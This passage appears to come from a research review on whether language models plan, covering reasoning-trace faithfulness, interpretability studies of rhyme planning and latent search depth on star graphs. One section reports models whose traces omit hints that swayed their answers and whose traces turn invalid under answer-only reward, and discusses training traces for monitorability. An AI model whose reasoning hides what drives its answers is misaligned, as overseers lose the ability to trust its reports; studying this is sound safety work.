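Bai, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *TsuGO*, extracted search trees from traces on Go problems in which the player must save or capture a group of stones. The trees' average maximum depth was between 2.5 and 5.4. Each branch ends with a verdict such as "win" or "lose" that seems to count as an extra level, which may partly explain why these trees look deeper than those for four-in-a-row.

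Depth again didn't separate strong models from weak ones. On the easiest problems, with no list of moves to choose from, Qwen3-VL-235B reached a depth of 5.1 and solved 15.8%, while Kimi-K2.5 reached 4.8 and solved 27.8%. In the better models' traces, the correct move appeared earlier and took up more of the text. Bai and colleagues conclude that directing effort to the right branch matters more than searching widely or deeply. They may be right, but a model already inclined toward a move for some other reason will also write more about it, and they didn't edit any traces to test whether the writing led to the choice or followed from it.

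The study describes the models as closer to blind search than to KataGo, a leading Go program. This is too harsh on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which solved 65% of the easiest problems, compared with 49% for KataGo limited to 200 simulations. On the hardest set, though, KataGo solved 43% and Gemini 19%. Google provided only summaries of Gemini's reasoning, so the study can't show how much Gemini searched.

### Traces that have nothing to do with the problem

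Some traces improve answers without containing any relevant reasoning. Valmeekam and colleagues trained their maze models on 500,000 examples, each with its own A\* search. They then shuffled the searches, so that each maze came with another maze's search, and trained a second set of models.

| Training data | Correct paths | Correct paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 10.0% | no trace |
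| Matching searches | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Searches from other mazes | 83.3% | 0% |

The shuffled traces were useless as directions through the maze, but the models that wrote them did slightly better than the models with real searches, and much better on some unfamiliar types of maze. This may be because the extra tokens give the model more forward passes, in which it can work on the maze without writing down its steps.

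The experiment shows that a model can learn to benefit from irrelevant text, but it does not show that the content of traces never matters, or that a model trained on real searches ignores them. Irrelevant text can harm models that have not been trained to use it. *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?* (Parfenova, 2026) gave Qwen2.5-32B chess positions together with short explanations written for other positions. The correct move was among the model's top three choices 26% of the time, down from 42% with the position alone.

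Valmeekam and colleagues also tested whether reinforcement learning that rewards only the answer makes traces more accurate. A model trained on less regular, cave-like mazes went from finding correct paths in 56.2% of new mazes of that type to 89.1%, but the share of those correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Another model's traces stayed about 98% valid while its answers improved.

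*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found that models also often reach the right answers to grade-school maths problems after invalid reasoning, especially when the problems are harder.

For very small models, rewarding correct moves may not teach search at all. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters this way to play noughts and crosses. The models often found the best move, but when the researchers rotated or reflected the board, they chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. Some inconsistency is harmless because several moves can be equally good, but a model that worked out where each move led should have found the same moves good on both boards. Accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board as a grid instead of describing it in words.

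### Influences the trace leaves out

Researchers call a trace *faithful* if it reflects what produced the answer. A trace can be unfaithful because it contains steps that did not affect the answer, like much of the lookahead in four-in-a-row, or because it omits something that did. To test for omissions, researchers usually add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option A. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether the trace mentions the hint.

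Anthropic used this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint had influenced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in that test, the model acknowledged it only 25% of the time, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

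These percentages depend heavily on the method. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) found that R1 acknowledged hints 59% of the time, compared with 39% in Anthropic's test. Young notes that three ways of classifying the same responses produced rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The comparison between models within Chua and Evans' study is more useful. The DeepSeek model without reasoning training acknowledged hints only 7% of the time, which suggests that reasoning training makes traces more faithful in this respect, though not fully faithful.

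Omissions also occur without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models giving the same answer to contradictory questions and justifying it with different arguments each time.

However, hint tests have limited bearing on planning. A hint lets the model answer without working through the problem, while a newly generated Blocksworld task has no such shortcut. A trace could fail to mention a hint, such as a professor's opinion, and still contain a search that the model needed.

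### Easy questions and hard ones

Whether the model needs its trace seems to depend on how difficult the question is. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B settled on an answer. They trained a probe to predict the final answer from the activations, and they interrupted the trace at different points and made the model answer. They also had another language model read the same partial trace and judge whether it had reached a conclusion.

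On MMLU, a broad test that relies mainly on recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost immediately, while the trace continued as if the model were undecided. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods started near chance and improved together. The researchers measured the gap between how fast the probe and the reader improved, where zero means they improved at the same rate. The gap for R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B it was 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions, its answers could be predicted from its activations earlier than from its traces.

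The study also gives some evidence that the "aha moments" in R1's traces reflect real changes in the model's internal state. Backtracking and sudden realisations appeared almost only in responses where the probe's prediction changed substantially. The results were inconsistent on whether the prediction changed at the same point in the trace as these moments, so a particular "wait" may not reflect such a change.

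A model can make a simple decision before it writes the reasoning that supposedly leads to it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict from a model's activations whether it would use an external tool, sometimes before it had written any tokens. When they altered those activations, the decision changed in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and test, and the model often justified the new decision in its trace. But choosing whether to use a tool is much easier than working out a long plan. For hard planning tasks, better evidence probably comes from the GPQA-Diamond results and from the sharp drop in GPT-5.5's maze scores when researchers switched off its reasoning.

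Developers can also change how closely traces match answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training a model to write traces that retain as much information as possible about the output that follows. This made it easier for other models to predict safety-related behaviour from the traces. So findings about one model's traces may not apply to its successor, even if their styles are similar.

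## Whether models choose later words in advance

To finish a rhyming couplet, a model has to write a second line that makes sense and ends on the right sound. It could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of that line, or it could pick the rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. Both methods can produce the same poem, so when a model answers without a reasoning trace, researchers have to examine its activations to find out which one it used.

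### Presence and use

Researchers usually start with a probe. They record the activations *h* at one position in many texts, then fit a formula, softmax(*Wh* + *b*), that turns them into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. If the formula predicts a later word correctly much more often than guessing from word frequencies would, the activations contain information about that word.

Ma and Rui first tested whether probes could predict later tokens in ordinary text. The probes did worse the further ahead the token was, and at eight tokens they were no better than predictions based on word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the break predicted it far better than probes predicted tokens eight ahead in ordinary text. So the models carry information about words this far ahead only where it is needed.

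The model may still not use this information. The last word of the first line comes just before the line break, and a model that attends to that word will pick up its sound whether or not anything later depends on it.

This is why Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, described earlier, are causal. They call it *forward planning* when a representation causes a later word, and *backward planning* when it also causes earlier words that prepare for that word. A model can plan forward without planning backward. For example, when it reads "The capital of Texas", its activations may already represent "Austin", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" next whatever the capital was called.

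Testing whether a representation affects a model's output requires changing the model's activations. Researchers can set some activations to zero (*ablation*), add or strengthen a representation (*steering*), or overwrite activations with ones recorded from a different text (*patching*). Ablation gives the most direct evidence that a model relies on a representation, because it removes something the model produced itself. Steering and patching insert representations, and Ma and Rui point out that a representation might affect the output only when researchers insert it.

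### "Rabbit" before the line begins

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's plain-language account, the researchers had guessed that Claude was writing word by word, with little planning for the ending.

Activations are hard to read directly because each number takes part in many unrelated computations. The researchers therefore trained a second network to imitate much of Claude's internal processing with 30 million *features*. Each feature is inactive on most text and often stands for one recognisable concept, such as a sound or an animal. They then traced which features had led to "rabbit". An important group was active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated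 features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit".

The imitation is imperfect, so a trace like this is only a hypothesis about Claude. To test it, the researchers changed the features in Claude itself, which only Anthropic could do. When they suppressed "rabbit", Claude switched to a line suited to "habit". When they suppressed both candidates and added a "green" feature taken from another poem, Claude ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. This change had an effect only at the line break.

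They then added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 other poems, and Claude ended the line with that word 70% of the time. The rest of the line changed to fit. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, it wrote a line ending in "the path of a lone white rabbit". One published example with "rabbit" added ends "like a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word.

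Backward planning also occurs in the carrot couplet. The "rabbit" features activated features for comparisons, which helped produce the word "like". Suppressing the "rabbit" features removed the comparison. Claude therefore met both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions several words in advance.

The study of poems by Lindsey and colleagues is strong evidence that a language model can choose a word in advance and write towards it, but weak evidence about how often models do so. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they looked at, and they don't know whether Claude had no plan in the others or their features missed it. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose to publish the successes.

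### From "accountant" to "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (April 2026) used the same general method on five open-weight Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task, finishing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", requires looking only one word ahead. In the 14-billion-parameter model, the process looks like this:

1. At the word "is", features for accounting become active, although the text hasn't mentioned accountants.
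2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" itself, or its first letters.
3. Those in turn activate features that promote "an" over "a".
4. The model writes "an".

A model can score 77% on this task without looking ahead by always writing "a", which is correct in 353 of the 458 examples. The two smallest models did this. Accuracy on the "an" examples rose with model size, and only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

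The researchers then set the planning features to zero where a model had correctly written "an", which made "an" less likely. Where a model had wrongly written "a", they made the features five times as strong, which made "an" much more likely. Strengthening randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither zeroing nor strengthening the planning features had much effect on the examples that needed "a", presumably because the models write "a" by default.

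Strengthening the features also worked in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which often got "an" wrong. Far fewer planning features were active when these models failed than when they succeeded, so they seem to have the mechanism but not to activate it reliably.

Most of the planning features' influence on "an" passes through the features for the article. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the planning features again but held all the others fixed, most of the benefit disappeared. This counts against a simpler explanation, that the model's internal representation of "accountant" happens to resemble that of "an" and so promotes the article directly, without the model working backwards from the noun.

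Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. That is hard to rule out for articles, but it doesn't explain success on a second task. Given "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", a model has to write "is" because the next word will be "1", and "is 1" is not a natural unit. The larger models did this correctly, while smaller ones often worked out the right number and still wrote "there are 1 dog". Working out a later word and using it to choose an earlier one are evidently separate abilities.

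The mechanism doesn't extend to every similar case. Results were worse on a Spanish version of the task, where the model has to choose between "el" and "la" before a noun. The features for the planned noun responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

Maar and colleagues found the article effect in many more models. They asked 23 open-weight models questions with answers such as "an eye" or "a heart", and steered the activations at the question mark towards the other answer. In every model, the article tended to change along with the noun. Looking one word ahead therefore seems to be common, even in models with a billion parameters.

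### Couplets in open-weight models

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning when the same Qwen-3 models wrote couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time, but it usually began the second line with little sign of a plan. For example, it followed "Fury burns where calm once stayed" with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". About halfway through the second line, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. They made the model attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. This is close to the improvising Anthropic's researchers had expected from Claude.

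The researchers also tried to force a plan. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for a different couplet's. In the larger models, the second line then rhymed with the new sound up to about 40% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed. To test whether these changes prepared for the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from the original and changed lines and had the steered model complete each one. It produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed lines didn't prepare for it any better than the originals.

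The exceptions were a few features in the larger models that represented one specific upcoming word, such as "night" shortly before "in the night". These features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. Adding features like these to the openings of children's stories sometimes produced whole phrases that fitted the word, such as "had a recurring dream".

The way models are trained may partly explain the weak results. A model learning from existing text always sees the real previous words. If it wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", it still makes its next prediction from the "an" in the text, so it never has to work around the error. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning puts more pressure on a model to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes.

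Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a method that needs less compute. They averaged a model's activations over first lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and multiplied the difference by 1.5. When they added the result to the activations at a single token, the model shifted from the first rhyme to the second. Without steering, Gemma2 9B, a mid-sized Google model, completed one couplet with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards the "light" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

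To test for preparation, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill the gap. Without the first line, the model had no reason to rhyme, yet all 23 models produced a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines steered toward a new rhyme led to that rhyme about as strongly as unsteered lines led to the original one. The researchers conclude that this kind of planning is universal in language models, starting at about a billion parameters.

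Both studies include Qwen-3 models, so their disagreement probably comes more from the tests than from the models. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model while it filled in the last word, which could easily hide a small contribution from the wording of the line. Maar and colleagues removed both the first line and the steering at that stage, so only the wording could help. Their test should be better at finding weak preparation, but it may also detect changes in the poem's subject. Many lines that rhyme with "light" are about light or night, so the steering may have changed what the poem was about as well as its sound. A line about something golden will often end in "light" even if the model did not plan the rhyme.

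### Where the rhyme is when the line starts

Ma and Rui (May 2026) asked which position the later words depend on once a model has read the first line. They tested Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters. In all three families, the rhyme information that their probes found at the line break was stronger in larger models.

The researchers then used patching, which replaces a model's activations on one text with its activations on another. For instance, while the model reads "She felt a sudden sense of fright", they replace its activations at one position with those from the same line ending in "fear". If the model's choice of later words depends on the activations at that position, the second line should end in a word that rhymes with "fear", such as "appear". The table shows how often the second line ended in the new rhyme when they replaced the activations in every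 layer at once.

| Model | Patched at the last word of line 1 | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break to choose its rhymes. The other models continued to rely on the last word of the first line. In Gemma-3-27B, that word affected the rhyme in the early layers but stopped doing so around layer 30, where the line break began to affect it instead. Patching the line break at layer 33 alone redirected 63% of the model's rhymes.

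The researchers traced the transfer to five of Gemma's *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position to another. Replacing the output of any single head at the break had no effect. A stricter test replaced all five but changed only what they copied from the rhyme word. This redirected 57% of rhymes, about 90% of the full effect. Replacing randomly chosen heads had no effect.

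The numbers are imprecise because they come from five pairs of prompts, and the 63% has a confidence interval of 48% to 78%. But a separate steering experiment, with far more data, showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

An effect in the first column of the table isn't enough to show that a model plans ahead. Patching the last word of the first line changes the model's representation of the sound it has to rhyme with, and an improvising model would also respond to that because it has to look up the sound eventually. The same problem affects Maar and colleagues' results, since most of their 23 models responded strongly only to steering at the last word. Steering at the line break had a strong effect in just two, Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. Size can't fully explain this if a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters stores the rhyme at the break and a Llama model with 70 billion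 doesn't.

A model that doesn't use the line break may still plan, since it could choose a particular rhyme halfway through the line. The rhyme word remains in the text, where the model can attend to it at any time, so copying its sound forward has little benefit. Using the break also doesn't prove that a model prepares for the rhyme. Ma and Rui measured only how the second line ended, and their prompts supplied its first three words, so they tested forward planning but not backward planning. Maar and colleagues did find signs of preparation in Gemma3 27B, which makes it the best-supported case among open-weight models.

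### Paragraphs and alternative paths

Studies of longer stretches of text rely much more on reading activations than on changing them. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) examined activations at the blank line between two paragraphs in text by Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta. They define a model as planning at a given scale if upcoming content can be decoded from its activations, the standard that Hanna and Ameisen reject.

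The researchers used two decoders. One copies the activations at the blank line into a fresh run of the model with an empty prompt, which then generates text. The other is a trained formula that maps the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph, which another program turns into text. They then scored how similar each result was to the real paragraph. A model with no information scored 0.20. The copied activations scored 0.43 and the trained formula 0.55, compared with 0.50 for a model given the paragraph's first five tokens and 0.82 for one given all of the preceding text.

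The activations therefore contain about as much information as the paragraph's opening words. A few opening words often reveal the subject, so the activations could match them without encoding the fifth word in advance. In one example, the real paragraph was about finding out what triggers your migraines. The trained formula produced a vague paragraph on managing migraines, and the copied activations produced one about sleep. When the researchers tried to decode an outline of the whole document from the start of the answer, they mostly recovered only its general subject.

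In a separate test on Gemma 2 9B, the activations contained almost no information about the next paragraph's topic until the model reached the blank line before it. The similarity score rose from 0.12 before the blank line to 0.48 at it. This resembles Qwen-3's rhyming, in which the model retrieved the rhyme only when it was needed.

Copying activations into an empty prompt is a kind of intervention, and it shows that the model can use what they contain. But in the original run, the model had access to the whole text and might have written the same paragraph without those activations. Pochinkov and colleagues also mixed layers from runs with different topics, again using an empty prompt, and found that layers about 60% to 80% of the way through the model mattered most. They acknowledge that the role of these signals in the model's normal writing is still an open question.

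Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compared planning horizons across tasks, using small models that they trained themselves. They compressed a model's activations on the prompt into one code, *A*, and the activations that determine a later token into another, *B*. They then measured the *mutual information* between the two:

I(*A*; *B*) = Σ p(*a*, *b*) · log [p(*a*, *b*) / (p(*a*) · p(*b*))]

This is zero when knowing one code reveals nothing about the other. If each code takes two equally likely values and the two always match, it is one bit.

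On sentences from an artificial grammar, the measure fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. It didn't fall this way in a path-finding task, where the model saw a list of connections and had to write a route between two fixed points. On the shorter routes, the model's activations on the prompt held more information about the second stop than about the first. The researchers compare this to working backwards from the goal, but they also offer a simpler explanation, that the connections leave less doubt about the stop next to the goal.

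One study gave a model tasks with two correct routes and a decoy, to test whether the model represents the correct route it doesn't take. On short routes, the model's activations held 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct route as about the decoy. On longer routes, where the model was right only 60% of the time, the ratio was 1.45.

This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that a model considers alternatives, but the evidence is correlational. The researchers never changed the activations, and they say they don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three ways such a signal could arise: the model may have worked out where each option leads, it may only represent how the points connect, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct the alternatives itself. The three can also occur together. Researchers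 could tell them apart by altering the unused route in the activations and checking whether the model's choice changes.

In stories, too, finding that activations reveal upcoming events doesn't establish that steering those activations changes which events occur. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) treats these as separate questions.

### Whether this deserves the name

Some of what looks like planning may be a by-product of predicting the next word well. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) contrasts two explanations. Under *breadcrumbs*, the computation that helps predict the current token also happens to help with later ones. Under *pre-caching*, the model does extra computation at the current token that is useful only for later ones. To test which occurs, the researchers trained models so that errors on later tokens couldn't influence what the models learned to compute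 at earlier ones. Their results suggest that models of GPT-2's size do little pre-caching and larger models do more.

In the article task, a model has to guess the coming noun to predict "an", so it would learn to represent "accountant" even if training rewarded only predicting the next token. The "rabbit" features are harder to explain this way, because the first word of Claude's second line was "His", which hardly depends on the later word "rabbit".

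Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another source of such features. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature that helps at one position can also appear at others where it has no immediate use. They found that the features in Gemma 2 that predict later tokens did not arise mainly from pre-caching. They attribute the lookahead to similar features being useful at different positions rather than to implicit planning.

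The researchers also show that pre-caching can be quite mundane. In one of their toy tasks, a model reads a random sequence and must then produce the tokens that most often followed "A". To do this, it has to record at each position whether the previous token was "A", long before that information is useful. Models couldn't learn the task with pre-caching blocked, but few people would call this kind of record-keeping planning.

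However, a feature's origin doesn't show how the model uses it. Claude's "rabbit" features may have started as a by-product of something else, but removing them still changed both the line's ending and the words leading up to it. This objection isn't very convincing in cases with that kind of evidence.

The stronger objection is that none of the interventions shows a model working out consequences. Claude had both "rabbit" and "habit" available at the same time, rather than a single fixed target, but nobody has shown that it considered what line each would require and chose on that basis. One candidate may have had the stronger activation. The step from "rabbit" to "like a" could equally be a learned association, since comparisons with animals are common in verse. A planner that handled Sussman's blocks this way would start towards its goal of putting A on B without checking whether its first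 move got in the way of the second.

Maar and colleagues defend the word "planning" by comparing models with people. Psychologists say speakers plan their sentences, although nobody thinks a speaker searches through all the ways a sentence might go. People's planning is limited and often relies on rules of thumb, and finding a rhyme for one line doesn't require much more than that. They accept that Kambhampati's argument about fixed computation per token applies to planning inside the activations, but think simple planning of this sort is still possible.

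Calling this planning is reasonable, as long as the word doesn't suggest more than the experiments found. If planning means choosing actions by working out what they would lead to, the rhyme experiments show only part of it. They show that the model selects a target word early and that this target shapes the words before it. They also involve only one early choice. Moving a pile of blocks takes a series of choices, each depending on the ones before it, and a model that can keep "rabbit" as a target for seven words may not be able to make such a series.

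## How many steps models can plan without writing them down

Planning a route or moving a pile of blocks takes a chain of decisions, rather than the single decision needed to choose a rhyme early. A model that has to answer immediately must work through the whole chain in its activations during a single forward pass. To measure how long a chain it can manage, researchers need a task with no shortcuts, so that longer problems require more work. Several groups have used star graphs for this.

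### One branch out of several

A graph is a set of points, called nodes, joined by lines, called edges. In a star graph, several branches of equal length lead out from one central node. The model receives a shuffled list of edges, the number of the central node and the number of a target at the end of one branch. It has to name the first node on the way to the target. This example has three branches of three nodes:

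```
          +-- 7 -- 1 -- 8  (target)
          |
centre 5 -+-- 2 -- 9 -- 4
          |
          +-- 3 -- 6 -- 0

edges as listed: 1 8, 5 3, 9 4, 7 1, 5 2, 6 0, 2 9, 5 7, 3 6
```

Nodes 7, 2 and 3 look alike from the centre because their numbers are random and each begins a branch of the same length. A model that has learned only to name a neighbour of node 5 will be right a third of the time, or 1/*k* of the time with *k* branches. To do better, it has to find out which branch leads to the target, node 8. The easiest way is to start at the target and work back. Node 8's only neighbour is 1, whose other neighbour is 7, which is next to the centre, so the answer is 7. The model could also work outwards from the centre, but it would have to follow several branches at once or try them one after another.

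Researchers count this as three steps because three edges separate the centre from the target. But two look-ups are enough to get from 8 to 7, so the depths they report are slightly high.

### Why ordinary training failed

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) introduced the task in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* and reported that models failed it completely. In their version, the model had to write the whole path, which in the example is 5, 7, 1, 8. Both transformers and Mamba, a different kind of network, did badly even on new graphs of the type they had trained on.

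Bachmann and Nagarajan blame the way models learn from existing text, where the model always sees the correct previous tokens. Once it has seen the 7, it can find the 1 by looking for an edge that contains 7, and it can find the 8 the same way. They call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's body language. The cheat works for every node except the first, which is the only one that requires looking ahead. When the model has to write a path by itself, it picks a branch at random and follows it correctly, even if it leads to the wrong end.

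This objection differs from LeCun's argument about compounding errors, which concerns a model that has a good plan but makes mistakes while writing it out. Here, the model never learned to choose the first step. A verifier could reject wrong branches until the model picked the right one by chance, but it couldn't elicit a plan the model doesn't have.

The failure depends on the order in which models write the path. They learn the task perfectly if they write it backwards, because finding each node is then a simple look-up. Bachmann and Nagarajan also had some success training a model to predict several tokens at once without seeing the earlier part of the answer. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) points out that a transformer's parameters can in principle encode a solution to the original task, and that the open question was whether ordinary training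 could find it.

### Easy cases mixed with hard ones

A tiny six-layer network did far better in Saparov, Pawar and colleagues' *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2025). It had to name the next node on a path to the goal in graphs that were more varied than stars, with one-way edges and paths that could split and rejoin.

Success depended on the training data. Randomly generated graphs usually require looking only one or two steps ahead, and a network trained on them was already unreliable at five. Saparov and colleagues then generated graphs in which every depth up to 20 was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. After 883 million examples, the network was nearly perfect across these depths. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) give the more cautious figure of at least 15 steps in *The Depth Ceiling*. A network trained only on depths up to 12 could also solve graphs at depths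 13 and 14, but no deeper.

To work out how the network solved the problems, Saparov and colleagues altered its inputs and attention and recorded which changes mattered. They found that at each node's position in the text, the network builds up a set of the nodes reachable from that node. If one layer has established that node 3 is reachable from 1, and 5 from 3, the next layer can record that 5 is reachable from 1. Each layer can roughly double the distance covered, so six layers are enough for dozens of steps. A fixed amount of computation per token does limit planning, as Kambhampati and LeCun argue, but the limit is not very low for this kind of problem.

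The network had an advantage over language models because each position could use information from the whole list of edges. A language model processes text from left to right, so what it computes at an early edge can't reflect later ones. The graphs were also small, with at most 41 nodes. Networks had more trouble learning the task as graphs got larger, and neither more parameters nor written intermediate steps solved this. Saparov and colleagues conclude that larger models won't learn to search robustly through standard training, but small networks trained only on this task are limited evidence for such a broad claim.

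There is stronger evidence that the training data matters. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes small transformers that learned to tell which nodes of a random graph are connected. They were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but got almost none completely right when a graph consisted of two separate chains, because they had learned a rule of thumb that usually worked on random graphs.

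### Three steps, five steps, seven steps

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis returned to star graphs in April 2026 and took away the easy cases. They trained each model on problems of a single depth and asked only for the first node on the path. Since guessing does better when there are fewer branches, they converted accuracy into a skill score:

skill = (accuracy − 1/*k*) / (1 − 1/*k*)

A skill score of 0 means the model did no better than guessing, and 1 means it was always right. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill score of 0.4 with two branches and 0.67 with ten. The tests used graphs with 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 branches, and a model got credit for a given depth if it clearly beat guessing on at least one of them. A model that was only guessing would pass a single test about once in 100,000 attempts.

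| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Further training on the task | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-8B | Further training on the task | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | No examples | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Three solved examples in the prompt | 7 |

The small network's three steps already contradict the complete failure reported in 2024, though the comparison isn't exact because Xu and colleagues removed the later nodes that made cheating possible. They were surprised by how little size helped. The larger models handled many branches much better, but long branches only slightly better. After training, GPT-4o could solve graphs with ten branches of three nodes (31 nodes in total) but not graphs with two branches of six (13 nodes).

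Five steps may not be a firm limit for the trained models. At that depth, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect with four or five branches but no better than chance with two or three, which should be easier. GPT-4o succeeded with every number of branches except four. It seems more likely that the models sometimes learn the method during training and sometimes don't. GPT-4o had only 100 training examples because of the cost. Xu and colleagues doubt that more data would help much, since the open-weight models had 2,000 to 10,000 examples and failed just as abruptly, but they don't rule it out.

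OpenAI doesn't let customers train GPT-5.4, so its seven-step result is a lower bound. Its score also declined gradually. With three examples in the prompt, its average skill was 0.99 at four steps, 0.82 at five and 0.63 at six, and it failed the test at eight. With no examples, its limit by the test's threshold was five steps, but at six it still beat guessing for all five numbers of branches, with skill scores from 0.10 to 0.23. Guessing alone would be extremely unlikely to produce all five results. The seven-step limit is therefore where the model's advantage becomes too small to detect with 100 questions per test, and the model was already making many mistakes before that.

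The researchers set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" and had to trust that this stopped all hidden reasoning. It probably did, because the model had trouble with eight steps, which should have been easy if it could write down even a few nodes.

### Finding the method and carrying it out

Models trained only on five-step problems could also solve longer ones. Qwen3-32B stayed above chance up to eight steps. The paper's summary gives eight as the overall maximum, but its detailed results imply nine for GPT-4o. When Xu and colleagues trained models directly on problems of six, seven or eight steps, the models never did better than guessing.

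Xu and colleagues explain this by separating the ability to discover a strategy from the ability to execute it. Training rewards a model only for the final answer. A model that traces back three nodes from the target in an eight-step problem still can't identify the right branch, so its answer is no better than before, and training doesn't reinforce tracing back until the model gets the whole chain right. The learning curves fit this account. The models first learned to name a neighbour of the centre, which brought them to the guessing rate. Then they either jumped to near-perfect accuracy or stayed at that rate while memorising the training examples.

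The same distinction helps explain the earlier results. Saparov and colleagues' training data included problems of one, two and three steps, so their network could learn to follow one edge, then two, and build up from there. Without those easy cases, a model has to discover the full method at once. The easy cases are probably the main reason for the gap between 20 steps and three, but Xu and colleagues' small network also read from left to right and had 100,000 different training examples, compared with 883 million in Saparov and colleagues' study. Measuring how much the easy cases contributed would require adding them to Xu and colleagues' set-up and changing nothing else.

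There is some evidence about the models' strategy. When the small network succeeded in cases with three or more branches, its attention was concentrated on the correct path, falling on the target in the early layers and moving back towards the centre in later ones. This is only suggestive, since the researchers didn't alter the attention patterns to see whether the answer changed. When a problem was too deep for the larger models, they often named a node on the correct branch that wasn't the first, which in the example would mean answering 1 instead of 7. Such answers made up 95% of Qwen2.5-7B's errors. It seems to have traced the path back from the target and stopped too soon.

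Xu and colleagues also found a limit on how many steps the small network could execute after being taught a strategy. They trained it to write out the path from the target, then gradually removed the written nodes from its training examples until it had to do all the steps internally. It could then manage six steps with two branches, twice as many as it had discovered by itself, but still no more than three steps with three or more branches.

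Language models that were allowed to write out the nodes solved 20-step problems, the longest tested, after only about 20 training updates. In the example, such a model would write "8 1 7" and take the last number as its answer. The task becomes easy once each step is written down, but this result doesn't isolate the benefit of writing, because the training examples also spelled out the method. A fairer comparison would let the model write anything and reward only the final answer, as in the training of reasoning models.

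Tracing back through a star graph is also simpler than most planning. The path back to the centre never divides, so the model doesn't have to compare alternatives, and following an edge doesn't change the graph. In Sussman's task, every action changes which blocks the hand can lift. Tracing seven steps in a star graph therefore doesn't imply that GPT-5.4 could work out a seven-action Blocksworld plan before writing its first word. It is still closer to planning than choosing a rhyme is, because the model picks its first move according to where that move leads.

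### Look-ahead in a chess network

The clearest example outside language of planning without written steps comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose neural network is a transformer that takes the squares of the board as input. Leela normally runs a tree search around the network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) studied the network without the search, choosing each move in a single forward pass.

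"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" reports that the choice of move by Leela Chess Zero's policy network depended unusually strongly on its activations at squares where later moves in the best line would land. Some attention heads carried information from those squares back to the squares of earlier moves. A probe identified the best move two turns ahead (the network's own move after its opponent's reply) with 92% accuracy.

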